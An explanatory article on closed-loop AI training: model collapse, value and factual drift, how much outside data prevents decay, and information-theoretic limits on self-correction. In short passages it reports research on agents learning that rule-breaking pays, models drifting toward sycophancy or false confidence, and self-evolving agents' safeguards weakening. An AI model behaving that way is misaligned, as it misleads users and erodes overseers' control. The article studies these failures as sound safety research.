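# Outside sources of truth for AI systems, and the limits of self-correction in closed systems

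## Closed loops, drift and outside sources of truth

An AI system runs in a closed loop when its data, the judgments on its outputs and the updates to it all come from the system itself. An outside source of truth, or anchor, is anything that can correct the system and whose verdict does not depend on the system's current state. An anchor can be a city archive, a program that checks proofs, a laboratory measurement or a person who rates answers. Without an anchor, a system may drift, meaning that it gradually moves away from the facts or from the values its developers gave it. How far a system can prevent its own drift is disputed. This matters in practice because developers now train language models (the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) partly on text from other language models, and often let a model grade the results.

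### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p(v | text so far) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u), with the sum running over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

The probabilities add up to one, and a token with a higher score gets a higher probability. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the model gives "19" a probability of 0.8 as the start of a year, and then gives "32" a probability of 0.5, it gives the year 1932 a probability of 0.4.

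Suppose a user asks such a model when a certain bridge opened. The model puts 40% on 1932, which is wrong, and 35% on 1934, which is right, and spreads the remaining 25% thinly over other years. These probabilities alone don't show that 1934 is correct. Software that always picks the most probable answer will be wrong every time, while software that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will be right about one time in three.

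These probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and computes a loss for each token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The lower that probability, the larger the loss, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce it. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so training on a page that dates the bridge to 1934 or 1932 raises the probability of whichever year the page gives.

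Developers then train the model further. They may fine-tune it by continuing the same procedure on a smaller set of selected answers. They may ask people or another model to compare pairs of answers, and train towards the preferred one. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each method requires a verifier, meaning whatever decides that an output is acceptable. The verifier can be a person, a program, another model or the model being trained.

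### How outputs become training data

Developers deliberately use some model output in training. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it trained both models on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then trained them towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it hires crowd workers to select preferred outputs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, adds that some of that model's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, and that the company may train on users' chats where users allow it.

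Synthetic data vary in how much they draw on sources outside the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one large model, uses "semi-synthetic" for web pages that a developer has augmented and for solutions that a model has generated or corrected for problems from existing sources. Fully synthetic data consist of tasks and solutions generated from scratch.

Model output also gets into training data by accident, through the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected statistically for errors in detecting AI text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the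 few hundred domains most central to the web's network of links, and 27.5% on the least central ones. So a developer who crawls the web for human writing also collects a good deal of earlier models' output. If a tourist office asked a model about the bridge and posted its wrong answer, "1932", the next crawl will collect the error, which will then look like independent evidence.

### Schaul's closed system

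Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, defines a closed system as one that has no inputs or outputs and changes over time. The system contains an agent that learns and does have inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. The observer may watch the agent, or copy it and test the copy, but the assessment cannot feed back into the system, so the agent must learn from internal proxies such as losses, reward functions, preference data or critics (models that score outputs). Schaul calls the process self-improvement when the agent's own outputs influence its future learning and the observer finds that its performance keeps rising.

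In the bridge example, the observer has the city's record that the bridge opened in 1934. The observer watches the model go from 40% to 60% on 1932, but can only record the change.

Schaul names three conditions for improvement in such a system. The feedback must be informative and aligned with what the observer cares about, and it must stay aligned throughout. This makes the initial design difficult, because a badly designed critic may become exploitable only later. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning, despite its reputation for self-correction, uses feedback to correct behaviour and cannot correct the feedback itself.

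The next condition is coverage. A self-improving agent determines the data it learns from, so it has to keep producing a wide enough range of outputs everywhere the observer cares about. Aligned feedback does not guarantee coverage. If the model's probability for 1934 had fallen to zero, even a perfect grader would never have a correct answer to reward.

The last condition is scale, meaning enough computing power, memory and capacity. Schaul treats it as a practical constraint that may be temporary and sets it aside when asking what is possible in principle.

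When all three conditions hold, Schaul argues, an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability. The argument, made in a position paper, rests on experience with reinforcement learning rather than a proof. Few people would dispute that the conditions are sufficient, but they disagree about whether feedback can stay aligned without anything outside the system to correct it. Schaul acknowledges the difficulty. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that keeps asking for them is not closed. Using a stored model of those preferences closes the system, but the model can then be exploited.

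A system can be closed, in the sense that no new information enters, and still be checked by something other than itself. Schaul's system may contain a proof checker, as it does in his own worked example from mathematics. Someone included the checker at the start, and its verdicts do not depend on the state of the agent. The case is harder when the judgments also come from the learner.

### Three kinds of drift

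Drift is movement away from a fixed standard, such as a range of answers, the facts or a set of values. A system can drift from one of these while keeping to the others.

Loss of diversity means that rare answers disappear. Its best-known form is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose rare cases and accumulate errors. Suppose the bridge model stops giving any year except 1932 and 1934, and the ratio between those two stays the same. It now gives 53% to 1932 and 47% to 1934, so a randomly drawn answer is right more often than before. But on other questions, where the true answer was among the rare ones, the model can no longer give it.

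A model loses factual accuracy when it assigns more probability to falsehoods, as when its probability for the false answer 1932 rises from 40% to 90%. The literature describes several ways this can happen. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from "concept drift", in which repeated self-training shifts a model's internal concepts away from their intended meanings. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) uses "drift" for errors in intermediate reasoning that compound when a model repeatedly trains on its own solutions.

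A system's values can also change while its beliefs stay the same. The bridge model might keep its 40% and 35% but stop telling users that it is unsure, because users gave higher ratings to confident answers. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a more serious version, in which an agent starts out following rules, learns from its own record of actions and outcomes that breaking them brings higher rewards, and shifts its policy accordingly. Better facts would not have helped, because the agent was right about the rewards.

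Value drift is not automatic, however. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized models a trait such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the outputs of the one before. Under ordinary fine-tuning the trait mostly persisted or faded, and it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents. It grew much more reliably when they used preference training, with the latest model's own answers as the preferred ones, and carried the weights over from cycle to cycle. When they restarted each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. The ordinary fine-tuning runs also generally restarted from the original model, which may partly explain why the trait rarely grew in them. A developer who continually updates one model does not have that fixed starting point.

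One remedy may therefore not fix all three problems. Keeping some of the original data protects rare answers. The city's record of the opening settles the year, but it can't restore the lost variety or settle whether a model should admit doubt. Whether it should admit doubt has to be judged against what people want from the system. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) accordingly ask for separate evidence that a system has really improved, including in truthfulness, and that its behavioural constraints still hold. They cite work in which a system's acceptance scores rose while its correctness by an external measure fell, and other work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety.

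### Working without people and being cut off from correction

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe a loop as closed to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. They distinguish this from a loop that has no people in it. A system may be autonomous because it needs less human labour, or because it writes its own code and schedules its own searches, but neither prevents outside correction. An automated scientist that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checkers might need hardly any human help and still be corrected by outside evidence.

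One real case is A-Evolve-Training, a system described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026). It ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, its internal development score reached record highs while its results on an external target did not change. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could do so only because it had an external result to compare with. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "closed loop" for systems that validate and apply their own changes without human review, so this run comes close to closed by their usage, though it was open by that of Zenil and colleagues. The term "self-improvement" can also cover systems that use outside sources. *Self-Improvement of Large Language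 Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the learning loop run automatically, but expressly allows outside verifiers and teacher models in it.

Some developers deliberately keep people and outside models in the loop. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its own experience in production. An external frontier model reviews and diagnoses the failures, engineers repair faults outside the model, and a person approves each new version. The stated reason is that a model diagnosing its own failures "would reinforce its own errors".

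External information can come from sources other than human text. Zenil and colleagues count a sensor reading or a failed experiment as external, and they add that a large body of human data may correct very little if it repeats what the model already represents. For example, if a model wrongly dates a bridge to 1932, a million more human-written pages with the same date would not correct the error.

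### Three kinds of loop

What matters, then, is how a loop decides what to keep. Zenil and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which can share the same neural components.

In a closed distributional loop, the model generates examples and its successor learns to match them. Out of a thousand answers about the bridge, about 400 will be 1932 and 350 will be 1934. By the standard of this training, the successor does best if it reproduces those proportions, 40% and 35%. If its proportions differ, for example because of chance in the sampling, there is no reason to call the change an improvement.

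In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly all the material, but something independent of the model selects from it. If the developer compares the thousand answers with the city's record and trains only on the 350 that agree, the model becomes more likely to answer 1934. Programs that learn chess by playing themselves are also externally evaluated, since the rules and the winning condition stay fixed however the program plays.

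A mechanism-seeking loop goes further and tests explicit hypotheses. The system might conjecture that 1932 is the year the builders finished the steelwork and 1934 the year traffic first crossed. If so, there should be no toll receipts from 1933, and a newspaper from 1934 should report a ceremony. The system derived these predictions rather than repeating them from its training text, and a search of the archive can turn up evidence against them.

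External evaluation is simplest when the criterion can stay fixed, as in chess. Broad self-improvement is harder because the evaluator itself may have to improve, and the more of the evaluation a system takes over, the less there is to stop it from mistaking internal agreement for correctness. Chen and colleagues add that a loop can be accurate, diverse and stable and still pursue a question that is no longer worth asking. Even a reliable checker would miss this failure, because detecting it requires a perspective outside the loop's own criteria.

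### The positions in dispute

One view is that outside sources are necessary. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that no society of AI agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and lasting safety. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* holds that reliable learning needs at least one stage of the loop anchored outside the model. On this view, without an outside source the bridge model will get from 1932 to 1934 only by luck.

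Others think internal checks can suffice if a model is capable enough, since it may recognise a right answer that it seldom produces. It can also check an answer against related facts from its training. For example, if the mayor who opened a bridge took office in 1933, an earlier opening date is probably wrong. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) partly supports this view. Models with roughly 12 billion parameters or more were better able to approach the results of training with true labels, while smaller ones often changed correct solutions into incorrect ones.

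Another view is that outside sources also drift, so they are only as reliable as whatever keeps them stable. The web now contains a lot of model output, and Roe and colleagues note that users' preferences may shift towards the tendencies of the models they use.

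## Training on a model's own output, and how much outside data stops the decay

In the simplest closed loop, each model learns to match the previous model's output. We can work out exactly how this loop behaves if we represent each language model only by the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

### Why a perfect copy improves nothing

Call the current model's distribution Q and its successor's R. For the bridge model, Q gives 40% to 1932, 35% to 1934 and 25% to other years. The successor trains on samples from Q with the usual loss, −log R(x) for each sample x, so its expected loss is

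E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

The first term, H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x), is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out the answers are and does not depend on R. The second term, KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/R(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using R to predict samples from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R = Q. Zenil and colleagues point out that the best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q.

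In the bridge example, if all years except the two leading ones count as one answer, an exact copy has an expected loss of 1.559 bits. A successor that swapped the probabilities of the two leading years, giving 40% to the correct 1934, would have a higher loss of 1.569 bits, so training would push it back towards the wrong answer.

### How sampling wears diversity away

A real successor learns from a finite sample. Suppose a program draws N answers from the current model, and the next model's probabilities are the proportions in that sample. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as V = 1 − Σ q², where q is the probability of each answer. V is the chance that two random answers differ. If the bridge model spreads its remaining 25% evenly over 25 years, V is 0.715.

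Now draw two answers from the next model. With probability 1/N, both draws land on the same item in the sample and must agree. Otherwise they amount to two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. Expected diversity after one round is therefore

E[V(t+1)] = (1 − 1/N) V(t).

With N = 1,000, each round removes on average a thousandth of the remaining diversity. After 1,000 rounds, about 37% is left (0.999^1,000), so the bridge model's expected diversity falls from 0.715 to 0.263.

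Rare answers can disappear much sooner. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample of 1,000, and once it is absent, no later model can produce it. Eventually only one answer remains. Sampling doesn't change an answer's probability on average, so each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, which is 40% for 1932 and 35% for 1934.

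Total collapse may take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected number of rounds before only one answer remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution. Since there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But that calculation treats the whole corpus as one sample. For the bridge, N counts only the samples about it. If there are twelve, the formula leaves 35% of the diversity after twelve rounds.

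### Mixing in outside data

Suppose next that a share α of each round's training distribution comes from a fixed outside distribution P. This share is the grounding fraction. Leaving sampling noise aside for the moment, the next model is

Q(t+1) = α(t) P + (1 − α(t)) Q(t).

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q(t+1) − P = (1 − α(t)) (Q(t) − P).

Each round multiplies the distance from P by 1 − α(t). After t rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is the product of these factors, which Zenil and colleagues call β(t). Suppose P is the city's record, which puts all its probability on 1934. If α stays at 10%, then β(10) is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the model's probability for 1932 drops from 40% to about 14% in ten rounds.

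If model output grows faster than human writing, a developer may be unable to keep the grounding fraction α constant, but the error can still vanish. For small α, log(1 − α) is close to −α, so log β is roughly minus the sum of all the grounding fractions so far. As long as no single α equals one, β goes to zero exactly when that sum is infinite. This can happen even if α shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

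With α(t) = 1/(t+2), the fractions of outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The surviving error is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which simplifies to β(t) = 1/(t+1). Outside data make up only 1% of the 99th round, but by then the probability of 1932 has fallen to 0.4%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

With α(t) = 1/(t+2)², the grounding fractions are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … simplifies to β(t) = (t+2)/(2(t+1)). This never falls below one half, so the model always gives the wrong year a probability of at least 20%. Over infinitely many rounds, the grounding fractions add up to only 0.64.

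Sampling noise adds a further requirement. Each round of sampling adds squared error in proportion to 1/N, while the outside data remove a fraction of about 2α of the squared error already there. These effects balance when the squared error is proportional to 1/(Nα). Zenil and colleagues show that the error vanishes if the grounding fractions have an infinite sum and Nα, the number of outside samples in a round, grows without limit. Under these conditions, the outside share can still shrink toward zero. If α(t) = 1/(t+2) and N = (t+2)², for example, the hundredth or so round has 10,000 samples, of which 100 come from outside.

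Most developers would want to know what happens at a fixed α and a fixed N. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, solve this case exactly for a simplified language model that predicts the next token in a given context. If R₀ is the expected squared error of the first model, which trains on N real samples, the error of later models settles at

R₀ / (1 − ((N − 1)/N)(1 − α)²).

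For N = 1,000 the formula gives these values:

| Fresh outside data in each round (α) | Final error, as a multiple of the first model's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 334 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.01 |

The error changes smoothly with the share of fresh data, and there is no threshold below which the loop suddenly fails. But a finite error can still be far too large, which helps to reconcile this result with more pessimistic ones. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small fixed proportions of real data as insufficient, and argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. In a test on artificial data in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, stayed stable throughout when 90% of each round's data were fresh.

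Bakshi and Chakraborty also show that if N grows from round to round, any constant α above zero eventually brings the error to zero. The result requires fresh samples from the true distribution, because reusing the original sample cannot make later models better than the first.

### The model-collapse experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiments on training models on their own output. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. The paper attributes collapse mainly to sampling error, but also to two other problems. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure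 may miss the best fit even with unlimited data.

For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. They tested every generation on real text by measuring its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). Fine-tuning on the real data had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

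When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original data, later generations got worse. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from plots in an earlier version of the Shumailov paper that perplexity rose, partly recovered, and ended 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, they saw only minor degradation. However, those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text.

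The damage is easier to see in the samples than in the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The output lost variety over the generations, as more of it was text to which the first model gave a high probability. It also accumulated errors, with a growing share of text that the first model would never have produced.

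The use of beam search to generate text probably made the decline steeper. Beam search keeps track of the five most probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability, so it systematically discarded less likely text in every round, whereas the decay formula assumes neutral sampling.

### Replacing data or accumulating them

In these experiments, most or all of the earlier data was discarded after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data and add the new. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to everything collected so far, depending on the condition. They trained a new model on the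 result and repeated the cycle.

The table gives the loss on held-out original stories. Temperature is a sampling setting, and lower values concentrate sampling on the most probable tokens.

| Model | First model | Accumulating, round 4 | Replacing, round 4 | Replacing, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
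| Llama-2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

With accumulation, the loss fell slightly below its starting value. Since the accumulating models also had more data to train on, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but consisted entirely of synthetic text. In this control, the 9-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.18 at round 4, better than with a small synthetic dataset but worse than at the start. Keeping the original stories therefore helped beyond the effect of having more data.

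These results come from tiny models and few rounds. The original stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They still worked as outside data for the small models, because their content did not depend on what those models had learned.

Results for images were less clear-cut. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained another kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, on photographs of faces. Its error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the faces it generated no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, though the model could still reproduce such details when it reconstructed a real photograph.

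They explain the difference between the conditions with linear regression, where one can calculate the error exactly. If s is the first model's error, then after n rounds the error is

- s × n, if each round's data replace the last;
- s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), if they replace the last but the dataset grows in proportion to n;
- s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if all the data accumulate.

After 100 rounds these come to 100s, 5.2s and 1.63s. Under accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms sum to less than π²/6, or about 1.645, however long the loop runs. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extend the result to a broad class of standard statistical models.

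Under accumulation, the original data's share of the training set at round n is 1/n. This share shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over rounds is infinite, as in the first of the two mixing schedules. The error stays bounded, but it doesn't go to zero because the original sample never changes.

Researchers now largely agree that models collapse when trained on synthetic data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case and lists accumulating real data among the remedies. Researchers disagree more about whether to call intermediate cases collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because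 they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because they reserved the word for error that grows without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that replacing all the older data is unrealistic, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model and the leading laboratories already hold large stores of older human text. They expect average error to stay under control as data accumulate, but they also expect models to lose rare cases. They say nobody knows how many or how fast.

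Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. They count a model as collapsed if synthetic data leave it worse than real data alone would have, and this can happen unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. In their theory, the best weighting for a single round of mixing discards almost all the synthetic data.

### The best mix of real and synthetic data

Later work gives synthetic data a larger role, at least for developers who cannot keep their old data. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) consider a developer who has to discard earlier real data, for instance because privacy law limits how long a company may hold it. Each round, the developer collects n new real samples, generates m synthetic ones from the previous model, and weights the real batch by w and the synthetic batch by 1 − w.

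Take the simplest task, estimating an average from data with variance σ². The new estimate inherits part of the old model's squared error e and picks up noise from both batches:

e(t) = (1 − w)² e(t−1) + w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² σ²/m.

Setting e(t) equal to e(t−1) gives the level at which the error settles. With k = n/m, it is

e = (σ²/n) × (w² + (1 − w)² k) / (2w − w²),

and the best weight is w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2. When the batches are equal in size, this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error is then also 0.618 times what the new real batch would give alone, an improvement of 38%.

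With ten synthetic samples for every real one, the best weight on the real batch is 0.27. Pooling all the data gives the real batch a weight of 0.09 and produces nearly twice the error. To avoid this, a developer must be able to tell real data from synthetic data.

Synthetic data help here because the previous model summarises real samples that the developer no longer has. A developer who kept every real sample would do better, with an error of σ²/(nT) after T rounds, which keeps falling as T grows. Dohmatob and colleagues' contrary advice may arise partly because they consider a single round of mixing, which has no earlier discarded real batches to recover. The golden ratio is the best choice only among constant weights. If the weight may depend on the planned number of rounds, and each round includes enough synthetic data, He and colleagues show that the error can fall almost as fast as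 it would with all the real data retained.

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) extends the analysis to linear models with more parameters than data points, which are somewhat more like neural networks. For the method that fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible coefficients, the best weight is again 0.618. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, it is at least one half in all the paper's main cases. But mixing reduces only the part of the error that comes from noise. In the exact-fit method, another part arises because there are too few data points to determine all the parameters, and no choice of weights removes it. With twice as many parameters as data points and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, that part equals half the strength of the signal.

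### Must correction outpace error?

Some people on internet forums claim that a self-training loop is stable if and only if corrective information arrives faster than errors accumulate. Whether this is true depends on how the errors grow.

In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, each round of sampling adds about the same amount of error, while outside data remove a fixed fraction of the existing error. The loop can therefore stabilize even when errors initially arrive much faster than outside data remove them, contrary to the forum's rule. With N = 1,000 and α = 1%, sampling adds R₀ of error in the first round of retraining, about fifty times the 2% of R₀ that outside data remove. As the error grows, so does the amount removed each round, and the two processes balance when the error reaches 48 R₀, though that much error may make the model useless in practice. Accumulation is an even clearer counterexample,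 since no outside information arrives after the first round and the error in the regression model still never exceeds 1.645 times its starting value.

The claim does hold when new errors are proportional to those already present. One such case, found by He and colleagues, is estimating the spread of the data rather than the average. A model that overestimates the spread generates data that are too spread out, which makes the next estimate proportionally noisier. In one dimension, with m synthetic samples per round, each round multiplies the expected square of the variance estimate by (1 − w)²(m + 1)/(m − 1), before adding the contribution of the real data. If this factor is one or more, the expected error grows without limit. To prevent that, w must exceed 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), a threshold that falls from 9.5% for ten synthetic samples to 0.1% for a thousand.

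The forum argument also implies that performance on unusual inputs will decline before average scores do. This prediction fits the mathematics of rare answers better than the general rule fits that of error. It is also consistent with the missing glasses in the face experiment, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that average error can hide failures on rare cases.

### What the models leave out of real training

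All these calculations measure success by closeness to P, which stays fixed and is correct by assumption, but real reference data can be wrong. If 60% of the fresh human pages about the bridge date it to 1932, mixing them in will raise the model's probability for 1932 from 40% towards 60%.

Developers also rarely know α, because a fresh crawl of the web includes AI text. A detector can raise the share of real samples but still increase the final error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are real, and a detector removes 80% of the synthetic samples and wrongly discards 10% of the real ones. The real share rises from 10% to 33%, but only 270 samples remain, 90 of them real. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula, the final error is then about 27% higher than without the detector, because the loop has lost real samples and the averaging effect of the synthetic ones. They add that synthetic samples become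 harder to detect as the model gets closer to the true distribution.

The simplest models also treat each context separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. It might therefore infer the bridge's date from other facts it has learned, or spread an error from one topic to another. Zenil and colleagues list other omissions, including the training algorithm's behaviour, changes in architecture, document retrieval and shifting objectives.

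Developers seldom train on unselected output. Filtering the output with a verifier changes the training data, but *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the model eventually converges on the verifier's beliefs. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) finds that a stricter filter can sometimes increase the error.

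## What information theory forbids and permits

The formulas for recursive training describe models that learn by copying samples. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, covers every closed loop, regardless of training method, model size or number of models. It limits how much information a system can contain about anything outside itself.

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

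The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about a quantity X. Learning another quantity, Y, may reduce that uncertainty, and H(X|Y) is what remains on average. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose that, before anyone consults a source, the bridge is equally likely to have opened in 1932 or 1934, which is one bit of uncertainty. A newspaper that gives the right year 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the date. If a clerk copies the year from the newspaper and writes down the wrong one 10% of the time, the clerk's note is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A copy of the note made with the same error rate carries 0.20 bits.

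A better clerk would lose less, but no clerk could get more than 0.53 bits out of the newspaper. To prove this in general, let X be the fact, D the data that a learner sees and Z whatever the learner produces. The learner may use random numbers but has no other access to X, so Z reveals nothing about X to someone who already has D. Statisticians call this arrangement a Markov chain and write it X → D → Z. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which counts the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two different orders:

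I(X; D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X; D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The term I(X;Z|D) is the information that Z adds about X for someone who already has D, and it is zero by assumption. Therefore I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D). The two sides are equal when Z preserves all the information D contains about X, as when the clerk copies without error.

### The case that outside sources are necessary

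Let Z(t) be the entire state of a system after t rounds, including its weights, its stored files and any critics it contains. In a closed loop, the system generates data from this state and updates itself on those data. That makes a chain from X to Z(t) to the data to Z(t+1), and so

I(X; Z(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z(t)).

The argument is strong because it covers any processing a system does, whether it filters its outputs, holds debates among a thousand copies of itself or rewrites its own training code. Random sampling produces a variety of candidate answers, but random numbers unrelated to the bridge can't show which one is right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, call the result "Generative Containment" and note that it holds for any way of generating data and any way of training on them.

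When an outside signal S enters the loop, Li and colleagues show that the bound becomes

I(X; Z(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z(t)) + I(X; S | Z(t)).

The last term is the information the signal adds to what the system already has. The city's record can therefore settle the date of the bridge, but a second copy adds nothing. Li and colleagues draw the boundary around the model alone, so they also count a frozen judge or a fixed set of grading rules as external, like the proof checker in Schaul's closed system. But such a judge can supply only a finite amount of information. After any number of rounds, the model can't contain more information about X than the starting model and the judge contained together, so a system needs new observations to keep learning about the world.

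### The self-evolution trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* uses this reasoning to argue that no society of AI agents can keep evolving in complete isolation and stay safe. It represents human standards as an ideal distribution, π*, which gives every possible output the probability it ought to have and puts nearly all of the total on safe outputs. A system is isolated if its next state depends on its current state and not on π*:

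P(next state | current state, π*) = P(next state | current state).

The states then form a Markov chain that starts from π*, and by the inequality the information they carry about π* can never rise.

Like a rare answer in the simple resampling model, a rare safe behaviour, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request, may be missing from a round's sample. Nothing in that round's training then directly maintains it. The paper assumes that if nothing similar appears in the sample either, the behaviour loses on average at least a fixed fraction of its probability, apart from a small remainder. The lost probability may go to unsafe outputs, or to other safe outputs, so that the system repeats a narrower range of them. The paper measures lost safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the system from π*, which grows in both cases.

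To test the prediction, the researchers ran two kinds of loop for 20 rounds with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, a questioner set problems for a solver and both learned by reinforcement. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, they measured how the models responded to harmful requests under a standard automated attack, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. In the reinforcement loop, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. In the memory loop, resistance to the attack declined more slowly but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell faster, possibly because the summaries spread errors from one agent to another.

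The models already gave quite harmful responses under attack at the start, so the experiment shows weak safeguards getting weaker. It also compared two supposedly isolated designs with each other and had no version that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

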